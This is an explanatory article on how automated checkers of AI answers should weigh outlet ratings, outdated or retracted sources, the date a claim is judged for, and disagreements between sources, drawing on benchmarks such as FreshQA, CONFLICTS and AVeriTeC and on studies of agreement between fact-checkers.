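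Critics also disagree about which way the ratings lean. The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit* accuses another service, Ad Fontes Media, of favouring left-leaning outlets. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues make nearly the opposite objection, arguing that the idea of scoring outlets for bias grew out of a conservative campaign to discredit the press. An analysis in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025) found no evidence that NewsGuard is biased against conservative outlets.

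### Good outlets and wrong pages

Even a perfect outlet rating would average everything the outlet publishes, while a checker needs to judge one page and often one sentence. The Icelandic reviewers flagged eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site that 61% of the public considers politically independent. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public, not on the newsroom's own reporting. Conversely, Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often republish Associated Press articles, so rejecting those sites would also reject some accurate reporting.

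Fact-checking every page would avoid this problem, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers use outlet ratings instead. These ratings also leave out most sources. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes an analysis of 29 million Wikipedia citations that matched only 10.4% to a reliability rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. NewsGuard's scores covered 16% of the posts with links in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025). A small museum like the invented Ostwick is unlikely to have a rating.

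A list of trusted sites may also have little effect on what an AI system cites. Einarsson and colleagues tested the web-search system on their questions with and without such a list in its instructions. The list raised the share of citations to the listed sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five still went elsewhere.

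## How should a claim be judged when its source is out of date?

Outlet ratings are rarely useful for spotting outdated pages, such as the Ostwick Museum's staff page, which still names Lena Varga as director. To judge a claim that relies on such a page, a checker has to choose the date for which the claim should be checked.

### Four dates

Four dates can matter: when the fact was true, when the source was published, when the AI wrote its answer, and when somebody checked the answer. A fact is usually true for a period, with a start and an end.

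Suppose Varga was director from 2019 until June 2025, and the museum last edited its staff page in 2023. An AI model writes "Lena Varga is the director of the Ostwick Museum" in March 2025 and again in September 2025, citing the staff page both times. A rater checks both answers in December 2025. The page supports the claim in both, but whether the claim is true depends on the as-of date the rater uses:

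| As-of date | Answer from March 2025 | Answer from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the museum edited the page (2023) | True | True |
| When the AI wrote the answer | True | False |
| When the rater checked it (December 2025) | False | False |

If the rater goes by the page's date, both answers pass, and the check only shows whether the page supports the claim. If the rater goes by the date of the check, the March answer fails because of something that happened three months after the model wrote it. The date of the answer is usually the fairest choice for scoring a model, since "is" normally means "is at the time of writing". But someone deciding in December whether to rely on the old answer should check whether it is true in December. Some questions include a date, so "Varga" is the right answer to "Who ran the museum in 2020?" whenever the model gives it.

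The choice matters even more when developers keep verdicts for training. "True" is a correct label for the March answer, but a developer who reuses it in 2026 without its date teaches the model that Varga is still the director.

### Three rules for changing facts

The most lenient rule, used in the comparison of WebGPT with Reddit, accepted an answer if it had been accurate at any point in the last ten years. Nakano and colleagues gave the example of the question "Who is the current US president?", for which Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers.

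This was reasonable for that comparison because the Reddit answers came from a dataset published in 2019, and a stricter rule would have marked some of them down just for their age. But the looser rule would be a poor one for general use, because it doesn't reward a model for choosing new information over old. If a job gets a new holder every two years on average, there will be about five changes in ten years, so about six different names would pass.

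SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of short factual questions, avoids the problem by including only questions whose answers shouldn't change. Such a test could include the question of who became the museum's director in 2019, but not who the director is now. A model scores well by remembering or finding settled facts, for which a ten-year-old source can be as good as a new one. The answer key needs little upkeep, but a high score isn't evidence that the model detects outdated pages.

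FreshQA, a question set that includes changing facts, requires answers that are current at the time of the test, which rewards models for searching and for choosing up-to-date evidence. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 49 FreshQA questions about fast-changing topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 69.4% correctly from memory and 85.7% with web search, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.9% to 79.6%.

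The main drawback of such tests is that their reference answers must be kept up to date. Hu and colleagues examined faulty reference answers across their three question sets and found that 76% of the faults came from facts that had since changed. A rule that requires the current answer also marks "As of 2023, the director was Lena Varga" as wrong, even though that sentence remains true and warns the reader that the information may be old.

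### How fast sources go stale

How old a source can be depends on the claim, as a simple model shows. The model is only illustrative. Assume that a source was right when it appeared and that the fact changes at a constant average rate of λ times a year. Over any short time dt, the fact stays the same with probability 1 − λ·dt. Multiplying these probabilities over s years gives

P(source is still right) = exp(−λs)

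A fact that changes λ times a year on average lasts an average of 1/λ years. If a museum changes its ticket price every two years on average, λ is 0.5, and the price on an 18-month-old page has a probability of exp(−0.75), or about 0.47, of still being right. If the museum moves once every 20 years on average, the address on the same page has a 0.93 probability of still being right.

The formula also gives an age limit. For a 90% chance that the source is still right, s can be at most −ln(0.9)/λ. That is about eleven weeks for the ticket price and just over two years for the address. A single limit for all claims would therefore be too loose for some and too strict for others.

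Facts often don't change at a constant rate. A page naming the US president is very likely to be right for most of a four-year term but may become wrong at the next inauguration. When facts change on a known timetable, a checker would do better to ask whether an election or a scheduled price review has taken place since the page appeared.

### Why the newest page can be wrong

The s in the formula should be measured from the day somebody last established the fact, which can be long before the page appeared. Suppose a travel site published a page last week with a ticket price from a three-year-old leaflet, while a local newspaper phoned the museum six months ago and printed the price it was given. If s is measured from publication, the travel page has a 99% chance of being right and the newspaper 78%. The travel page's chance falls to 22% when s is based on the age of its information.

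Most tests of AI models don't cover this problem. Hu and colleagues examined LongSeal and HoH-QA, two earlier benchmarks that give models dated documents, some of them misleading. Nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct ones, so a model could succeed just by trusting the newest.

They therefore built a harder test of 144 questions in which the newest document was often wrong. Some of the new distractors answered a slightly different question. For a question about Grammy records, a 2026 page correctly reports that Taylor Swift has the most Album of the Year wins among artists, but the question isn't limited to artists. Other distractors were old pages with a new date. An article from before February 2024 lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied at four wins, and the test includes the same outdated claim with a 2026 date to imitate sites that republish old news for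 clicks.

GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it had only the right documents. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% when Hu and colleagues added outdated pages, to 55.6% when they also added pages that answered a different question, and to 43.1% when they included republished and invented pages as well. They added both kinds of false page together, so the last figure doesn't show how much harm republication does by itself. But the drop from 64.6% to 55.6% is fairly good evidence that a test whose only misleading pages are outdated ones makes models look better than they are.

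When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. They take this as a sign that models rely on surface signals rather than content. That conclusion seems a little harsh, since a careful human reader would also use the dates and be fooled.

### Reversed and retracted findings

Medical advice is hard to judge because a page can look authoritative long after the advice has changed. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Their medical examples include vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, and routine beta blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump well. Both were standard advice that experts later withdrew or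 narrowed.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the old answers as formerly correct. This is right for their legal example, the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. In medicine, it depends on how the claim is worded. "Guidelines recommend vitamin D and calcium to prevent fractures" was true until the guidelines changed. But if the later studies are right, "vitamin D and calcium prevent fractures" was false all along. In that case, a checker that treats both claims as outdated will wrongly mark the second as true for the years before the reversal.

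Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models on medical reversals. All twelve did very well on the 33 that were already years old. They did worse on recent ones, where OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 76% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% correctly. The recent questions may also have been harder for other reasons, because the two sets of questions covered different treatments.

Retrieval can fix this if it finds the new advice, but it can also make a correct model wrong. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and added one outdated document, with its year but no instruction to follow it. A Qwen model then got 19 of 51 answers wrong, and a Llama model 16 of 53. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, Qwen got 38 wrong and Llama 35. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that OpenAI's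 GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had right. Models that received a matching up-to-date document followed it 97% to 100% of the time, so they did use the evidence they were given but often failed to detect that it was outdated.

These models were answering questions, and a model might be more careful when it checks someone else's claim. However, checkers are usually told to rely on the retrieved documents rather than what they remember, which is close to the condition in which outdated documents did the most harm.

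A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the results reliable, often because of serious errors or fraud. The decay formula doesn't apply to retracted papers, because they may have been wrong from the day they were published. A checker has to look up a paper's current status, because copies on other websites may lack the retraction notice.

Suppose an AI answer cites a study in March and the journal retracts it in June because the authors made up the data. The study no longer counts as evidence for the claim, even when the claim is judged as of March. That information wasn't available to the model in March, which is a good reason not to call the answer careless, but it doesn't justify keeping the "true" label for training.

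### Outdated facts in news answers

The largest body of evidence on outdated facts in everyday AI answers comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, significant sourcing problems in 31%, and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

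The EBU and BBC list outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but don't count it separately. The 20% figure for significant accuracy problems also includes invented quotations and misread sources, so the rate for outdated facts alone is at most 20%.

Their examples show two ways that old facts get into answers, and newer sources would fix only the first. Sometimes the source was old, as when Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. At other times the source was current, but the model still gave outdated information. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page with the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

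The journalists judged answers by what was true when the assistant gave them, which in the museum example means the date of the answer. Answers about changing events did badly under this standard. Leaving sourcing problems aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Questions can also be hard for other reasons. The rate was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", presumably because that question mixes fact with opinion.

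The assistants have changed a lot since then, so these figures shouldn't be used to describe current models. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other groups have run newer tests. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, with timeliness as one of its five criteria. Most answers to many of the questions were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. Asking daily is useful because it can show how long an assistant's answers take to reflect a change, which a single round of questions can't.

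Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger American audit, which covered 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that 26% of the answers to "evergreen" questions had accuracy problems, compared with 44% for breaking news. That gap fits the idea that fast-changing facts are harder, but early news reports are also more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

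Outdated facts can also cost people money. When the British consumer group Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates that hadn't applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred people looking for lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists.

### Telling a checker when a source expires

One remedy is to give the checker dates along with the text. Ahmed and colleagues tested which dates help, using 50 of their reversals for which official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. A model saw the same old document, question and answer options twice, and only the date on which it was supposed to be answering changed. The first date was before the advice expired and the second was after. The score was

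G = R(valid) − R(expired)

R is the share of cases in which the model gave the old answer. A model that ignores dates scores 0, and one that always switches at the right time scores 1.

When the prompt gave only the dates, the four models tested barely changed their answers. When it also included when the advice stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-70B switched in 47 when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

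Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use information about validity but don't reliably work it out from dates. But the dates alone weren't enough to work it out. A guideline from 2015 reads the same in 2016 as in 2026, so unless the model already knows about the reversal, it can't tell from the page that the guideline has expired. The hard part is finding the expiry date, and once the prompt gives it, the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what to put in a checker's prompt than about how well models reason.

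Structured databases supply some of these dates. *FRESCO* (2026), a test for programs that rank search results, takes them from Wikidata, which records when many facts began and ended. It matches these facts with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, then dates every question and passage. Some passages are recent but don't contain the answer, while others are informative but outdated, so a program can't succeed by sorting on date or topic alone. Facts like a small museum's ticket price are unlikely to have such a record, so a checker has to search for a later page that announces the change.

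Ranking newer documents higher also helps, though not by much. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking program on sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, adding recency to the ranking cut 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points from the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

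Another approach is to collect evidence from more than one date. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, built a checker that searches for evidence from the time of the claim and from the present, and puts it in date order. It gives priority to primary sources, such as an official record or the original post, over news reports about them. This should help with the travel page and its three-year-old leaflet, since a checker that consults the museum gets both the price and the museum's own date for it.

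Newer evidence can still lead to the wrong verdict if the checker ignores the date the claim refers to. One of Eldifrawi and colleagues' test claims was that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't stop the general public from catching coronavirus. The dataset labelled it "true", based on evidence from 2020. Their checker found a 2021 article explaining that officials had discouraged mask-wearing early in the pandemic to save supplies for health workers, and had later reversed the advice. Three language models then classified the claim as false, and Eldifrawi and colleagues use the case as an example of outdated evidence in the dataset. But the claim is about what the Surgeon General had said in early 2020, so a later change of advice can't make it false.

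## What should a checker do when sources disagree?

Sources can disagree about a claim because a page is outdated, a reporter made a mistake, researchers got different results, or two pages cover slightly different questions. A checker has to work out which of these happened before it can give a sensible verdict.

### Types of disagreement

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, gave AI models questions along with Google search results, and judged how the models handled disagreements between the pages. For their benchmark, CONFLICTS, they sorted 458 questions into five types and decided how a sensible person would answer each:

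| Type | What the pages look like | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Same answer, perhaps in more or less detail ("April 1912" and "10 April 1912" for the Titanic's departure) | State it directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Different answers that one person could accept together (whether public transport beats driving depends on the city) | Combine them, without presenting a debate | 115 |
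| Conflicting opinions or research | Incompatible answers, with pages arguing for different sides (whether fasting helps people with diabetes) | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Incompatible answers because some pages are older | Give the newest answer, and perhaps mention the older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | Incompatible answers, at least one of them probably false or misleading | Ignore the wrong page and rely on the others | 5 |

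"Misinformation" is a harsh name for the last type, which includes honest mistakes. For example, one page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. Another page lists the season as running from 4 April to 30 May, so somebody presumably mixed up the first and last episodes. A checker that can explain an error this way has a much better reason to reject the page than one that only notices that more sources disagree with the page than agree.

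The Ostwick Museum examples cover three of these types. The old staff page is outdated, the newspaper's wrong opening year is misinformation in Cattan and colleagues' sense, and the conflict between the catalogue and the historian is a dispute about research. If one page lists the museum as closed on Mondays and another lists it as open daily in August, the two are complementary, because both can be right.

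Search results for the question "How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage?" included three different numbers. One page gave 37 and another 38. A third listed 32 countries by 2022 and added Andorra, Estonia and Greece, for a total of 35. A vote wouldn't help because only one page supports each number, and averaging wouldn't help because the result, 36.7, isn't a whole number of countries.

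A careful checker would first ask whether the pages count the same thing. A country can recognize marriages from abroad without allowing them at home, and a total can depend on whether the list treats Taiwan as a country. If the pages do count the same thing, the checker would then find out how old each one is. Countries rarely repeal such laws, so the highest number is probably the newest, but a list of countries with the date of each law would be better evidence. Cattan and colleagues attribute the differences to the pages' ages, so the expected answer is the most recent number. A model may add that older pages give lower numbers, but it shouldn't present the three numbers as rival opinions.

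CONFLICTS tests answers, but a checker judges claims that somebody else has written, so the wording of the claim also matters. "Fasting is good for people with diabetes" is neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted if the research conflicts. But the same pages fully support "Sources disagree about whether fasting is good for people with diabetes". A checker that penalizes both claims because it found a conflict would mark a model down for describing the conflict correctly.

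### How people and models handled the questions

Cattan and colleagues deliberately took the questions in CONFLICTS from datasets likely to produce disagreements, so the counts don't show how common each type is on the web. These datasets include FreshQA, which has questions about changing facts, and ConflictingQA, which has yes-or-no questions with evidence on both sides. They describe 297 of the 458 questions (65%) as conflicting, but this includes the complementary type, where the different answers can all be correct. The pages gave incompatible answers for 182 questions, or 40%.

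Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question independently and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They read passages of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) from each page because Google's short snippets could make pages seem to conflict when they didn't. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that these years referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.

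Annotators found only five cases of misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that search engines keep most misleading pages out of the top ten results. But the annotators took the correct answers from the search results, so if every page had repeated the same error, they would have seen no conflict.

The models were fairly poor at naming the type of conflict, with accuracy from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%. When the models answered a plain prompt, the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of their factual sentences, but only 59.4% to 68.3% of the answers dealt with the disagreement in the expected way. Checking only for support would therefore have missed most of the problem.

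The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons before answering, show where the trouble was:

| Type | Plain prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt gives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

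With a plain prompt, the model described disputes as expected only 36.2% of the time. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of its failures and found that on disputed questions it gave one view, or gave several but strongly favoured one. On questions with a single right answer, it often hedged or listed unnecessary alternatives.

The answers were graded by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with people on 89% of 100 test examples and may have favored its own answers. Neither problem could easily explain an increase from 36.2% to 73.3%, since the same model graded both sets. These models are also more than a year old, so the percentages are better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of how often current models make them.

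### What labels can the checker use?

A checker can report a dispute only if its instructions include a label for one. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) added "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual three labels of supported, refuted and not enough evidence. Their dataset, AVeriTeC, has 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. The new label applies to about 300 of these claims, or 6.4% of the training set, 7.6% of the development set and 6.3% of the test set.

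Some of these cases involve no disagreement between sources. A claim is cherry-picked if it is technically true but leaves out something important. The guidelines give the example of "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. That claim would get the label even if every source agreed about Alice's career. The label can also apply when a claim omits somebody's recent change of position. But a claim about a whole period is refuted if it is false at any point in that period. For example, "Poland has had no terror attacks" is refuted because the evidence showed some after 2015.

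AVeriTeC also has a stage called dispute resolution, which works as follows:

1. An annotator searches for evidence, records it as questions and answers, and gives a verdict.
2. Another annotator, who sees only the claim, its details (such as speaker and date) and those questions and answers, gives a separate verdict.
3. If the verdicts differ, new annotators add or reword questions, look for more evidence where needed, and repeat the check.
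4. If the verdicts still differ, the researchers discard the claim.

About 27% of the claims in the final dataset went through this extra round. A claim enters it when the annotators disagree with each other, regardless of whether the sources do. If both annotators conclude that the evidence conflicts, the claim keeps its conflict label and skips the round. Often, the first annotator considered the evidence sufficient and the next one didn't. In that case, the guidelines require the new annotator to look for more evidence before choosing "not enough evidence".

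Under the guidelines, annotators who find several answers to a question should also try rewording it until it has only one. "How many countries allow same-sex marriage?" might get three answers, while "How many countries allowed it at the end of 2022?" should get one. Automated checkers would also benefit from doing this, because it removes conflicts caused by a vague question and leaves those that come from the evidence.

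Annotators used the extra label sparingly, although it could have let them avoid hard decisions. When a second set of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa, a measure that allows for chance. With four labels, this means the two sets reached the same verdict on about 71 of the 100. The label's frequency is a poor guide to how often sources conflict about claims in ordinary AI answers, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, and discarding claims that annotators couldn't agree on probably removed some of the most difficult conflicts.

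Finding one page that supports a claim and another that refutes it isn't enough to establish a conflict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a simple automated checker that labelled a claim as conflicting whenever it found both supporting and refuting evidence. Only 10% of those labels were correct, even when people had collected the evidence. The checker's stance model, which is small by today's standards, often misclassified background information as refutation. GPT-4 did better in Ge and colleagues' work on CONFACT, but people confirmed fewer than half of the conflicts it flagged.

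Most other schemes have no label for conflicts. Suppose an AI answer claims that the Ostwick Museum owns the oldest map of the county, and a checker finds the catalogue and the historian's article, which disagree. With AVeriTeC's labels, the checker can report conflicting evidence. With the usual three labels, it has to side with one source or choose "not enough evidence", even though both sources are good and the same label covers claims that nobody has written about. VeriScore would mark the claim unsupported, the label it also gives to invented claims. LongSearchEval reserves "unverifiable" for pages that won't load, so a checker using it has to label a claim correct or incorrect even when the cited pages conflict.

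These choices affect what a developer can learn from the scores. A model that invents facts and a model that asserts one side of real disputes could each have 20% of their claims marked unsupported, although they need different corrections.

### What fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors do

Professional fact-checkers have detailed rules for collecting evidence. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, has independent assessors judge each membership applicant's work against 31 criteria. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires members to use the best available primary sources, such as an official record or the person concerned, and to explain any use of secondary ones. Members must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They must also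 present the evidence on both sides, disclose interests that might affect a source's accuracy, and try to contact whoever made the claim.

Under these rules, a fact-checker looking into Paul Pogba's supposed retirement would start with Pogba or the French football federation and treat newspapers as secondary sources. The fact-checker would still have to mention the news stories so readers could see why the rumour looked credible.

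The code doesn't require sources to be independent, so two newspapers that copied the same website would satisfy the requirement for more than one source. Its rules also don't determine the verdict, so two members could follow every rule, publish the same evidence for and against a claim, and rate it differently.

Wikipedia's editors have more guidance on conflicts, partly because an encyclopedia often has to describe disputes. Under the rule of due weight, an article gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among readers or editors. The views of tiny minorities usually get no space, except in articles about those views. If reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, the article describes both positions. Editors shouldn't present a seriously contested claim as fact or an uncontested fact as opinion.

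Due weight works better for conflicting interpretations than for conflicting facts, such as a birth date. For plain factual errors, Wikipedia's essay on when sources are wrong, which is advice rather than official policy, recommends asking which source was in a position to get the fact right. A secondary source is unlikely to be more accurate than a primary one about the spelling of a name, and a later source is unlikely to be more accurate than one from the time about the wording of a quotation. A specialist usually knows more than a general reporter about a technical matter.

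These assumptions no longer hold if the source less likely to be right explains why it disagrees. An atlas is normally more reliable than a newspaper on how to spell a place name. But if the newspaper adds that most maps misspell the name, it becomes the more credible source, because its reporter evidently knew about the other spelling and had a reason to reject it. A checker that only extracts and counts the pages' answers would miss this explanation.

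The essay matches the response to the size of the problem. If one source gives a birthday as 31 January and all the others give 13 January, editors can just use the right date. A widespread error may need a footnote, and if no account clearly wins, the article can set out the competing versions. Sometimes editors leave the matter out, as they did with a claim from a single fact sheet that 60 workers had died building the World Trade Center. Such a high death toll would almost certainly have attracted more coverage, but the editors had no better figure.

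A checker can't skip a claim that is already in the AI answer. For the World Trade Center claim, "not enough evidence" would be a reasonable verdict, with a note that the only source is weak. "Supported" would be accurate only in the sense that a source contains the number, and "refuted" would go too far because no source gives a different toll.

### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Researchers have compared the verdicts of fact-checking organisations for years and drawn nearly opposite conclusions, sometimes from the same figures. Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Both outlets had rated only about one statement in ten. According to the encyclopedia article *Fact checking*, there were 77 such statements, and the outlets gave the same rating to 49 and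 close ratings to another 22.

The encyclopedia article counts the close ratings as matches and reports about 92% agreement. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes the abstract of an early version of Lim's paper, which found "little agreement" and a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. The Washington Stand, a conservative advocacy outlet, gives the kappa as 0.47 and cites it as evidence that fact-checkers often disagree. The formula is

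κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching ratings and p_e is the share expected by chance. The observed share is 49/77, or 0.64. A kappa of 0.47 then implies that chance alone would produce about 0.31, so the outlets covered a little under half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Both summaries are a little misleading. Ordinary kappa treats "false" against "mostly false" as just as bad a mismatch as "false" against "true", which makes two outlets with similar views look further apart than they are. But close ratings are easy to get on a short scale. Two people picking at random from five equally likely ratings would land on the same or a neighbouring one 52% of the time, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The outlets did fairly well on outright falsehoods and truths, according to the published abstract, and agreed less in the ambiguous middle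 of the scale.

A much larger comparison produced a more favourable result. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match 11,639 articles by the fact-checking site Snopes with 10,710 by PolitiFact, all from January 2016 to August 2022. They found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked, and the ratings were identical for 521 (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs and judged only one to be a real contradiction.

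They attributed 98 of the mismatches to different rating systems, since Snopes has extra labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire". In another 59, the two sites had focused on different aspects of the claim. In 57, the software had paired claims that weren't quite the same. For example, according to Penn State's account of the study, Snopes rated "Five people died" in the US Capitol riot as true, while PolitiFact rated "Only one person died on that day" as false, and these verdicts are compatible. The remaining 14 pairs include the one contradiction and cases where the sites had checked the claim at different times.

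The study is good evidence that Snopes and PolitiFact rarely report incompatible facts, but weaker evidence that they give the same verdict. For the claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes chose "False" and PolitiFact "Mostly False". Both agreed that salaries hadn't changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because office budgets had increased. Lee and colleagues don't count this as a contradiction, but anyone who used the ratings to train a checker would have two labels for the same claim. Even after the researchers merged "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false", 193 of the 749 verdicts (25.8%) differed.

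In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in the Washington Post's and PolitiFact's work on Donald Trump's first presidency. The outlets agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was basically true or false. The study was about false and misleading statements, so it can't show how well the outlets would agree on a more even mix of true and false statements.

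Some comparisons did find disagreement about substance. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three fact-checkers' work on climate change, the influence of racism and the national debt. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. The Washington Stand also cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which three fact-checkers were unanimous on only 49.3% of 207 articles. Three people are less likely to all agree than two, and they have more to disagree about in a whole article than in a single claim.

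Part of the dispute is about what ratings are for. Poynter (2017), discussing Lim's preliminary results, describes ratings as "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warns that editors' standards may shift over time. On that view, two outlets haven't failed if they agree about the evidence but disagree about how much a misleading detail matters. But any mismatch is a problem for a researcher who uses their ratings as an answer key.

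Together, the studies suggest that professionals usually agree on whether a claim is basically true or false but often disagree on finer grades, so it would be unreasonable to expect an automated checker to reproduce ratings on a five-point scale exactly. However, nearly all of these comparisons involve a few large American fact-checking projects, while Ryan (2026) reports a count of 437 active projects in June 2026. The comparisons also cover only claims that two outlets both considered worth checking, which are probably better documented than the minor details in most AI answers.

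### False balance and false certainty

A checker can go wrong by presenting a settled question as open, which is called false balance, or by declaring one side right while well-informed people still disagree. Instructions that reduce one of these mistakes tend to increase the other.

The CONFLICTS results show this trade-off on a small scale. When Gemini had to name the type of conflict before answering, its success on disputed questions rose by 37.1 percentage points, or about 43 questions. Its success on questions without a conflict fell by 3.7 points, or about six questions. That is a large net gain on the benchmark, which has about 1.4 questions without a conflict for every disputed one. If questions without a conflict were more than about ten times as common as disputed ones, and every mistake counted equally, the instruction would do more harm than good. They may well be that common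 in ordinary use.

False balance is a concern mainly because a web search can turn up an opposing page for almost any claim. Some pages, for example, deny that astronauts landed on the Moon. If a checker marks a claim as disputed whenever it finds such a page, anyone with a website can change its verdicts, and people with a commercial or political interest in doubt have a reason to publish more pages. Readers who see "sources disagree" beside well-established facts also can't use that label to tell when experts are truly divided, so a checker that hedges on everything is of little use even if it is never plainly wrong.

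Those more worried about false certainty can point out that a consensus among reliable sources is sometimes mistaken. In late 2012, Wikipedia's article on priming, the psychological idea that a brief cue can influence later behaviour, described it as real and well supported by research. A few months later, evidence began to emerge that other researchers couldn't reproduce many of the studies. Wikipedia's essay on when sources are wrong defends the earlier article because it reflected the research of its time. That defence is fair to the editors, but readers in 2012 would have been better off knowing about any early doubts. The medical reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected are a similar warning. If a checker gives a flat verdict and leaves out a dispute, readers have little reason to look further.

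How confident a checker should be before it declares a question settled depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the majority view is right, L the cost of stating that view flatly if it is wrong, and B the cost of calling it disputed if it is right. Stating it flatly has an expected cost of (1 − p)·L, and calling it disputed has an expected cost of p·B. The flat statement is therefore better when

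p > L / (L + B)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the checker should state the majority view whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong flat statement is nine times as harmful as the other mistake, as it might be for the dose of a drug, the checker needs to be more than 90% sure. A checker can therefore reasonably require more certainty in medicine than for television trivia. But the checker has to estimate the probability that the majority view is right from the same sources whose reliability is in question, and in 2012 the sources on priming would have made that probability look high.

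A checker can better tell a real dispute from a manufactured one by looking for sources that describe the state of the field. According to Wikipedia's page on not "teaching the controversy", if a field has a genuine controversy, sources from and about that field will report it. For the question about fasting and diabetes, a checker would look for a recent review of the research instead of counting the pages for and against. If a review concludes that the trials have conflicting results, the claim is disputed even if nine of the ten search results recommend fasting. If the reviews agree and the only objections are on personal blogs, the claim isn't meaningfully disputed.

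This test may detect new disputes late, because reviews and textbooks appear well after the first contrary results. It also fails for small local matters, such as the oldest map in the invented museum's county, because nobody will have written a review of the evidence. In such cases, the Wikipedia page advises editors to attribute each position to its source and ask other editors for help. A checker could similarly record who holds each view, mark the claim as disputed, and pass it to a person if the answer matters enough.

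An AI answer can report a disagreement without declaring one side right or giving both sides equal space. For example, it can say that most historians favour one date and that one disagrees, which is roughly what due weight requires. To check the claim that most historians favour that date, a checker needs to know how many historians hold each view. Counting the pages that give each date is a poor way to find out, because if ten pages give the same date, nine may have copied it from the tenth.

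## How much should each further source count?

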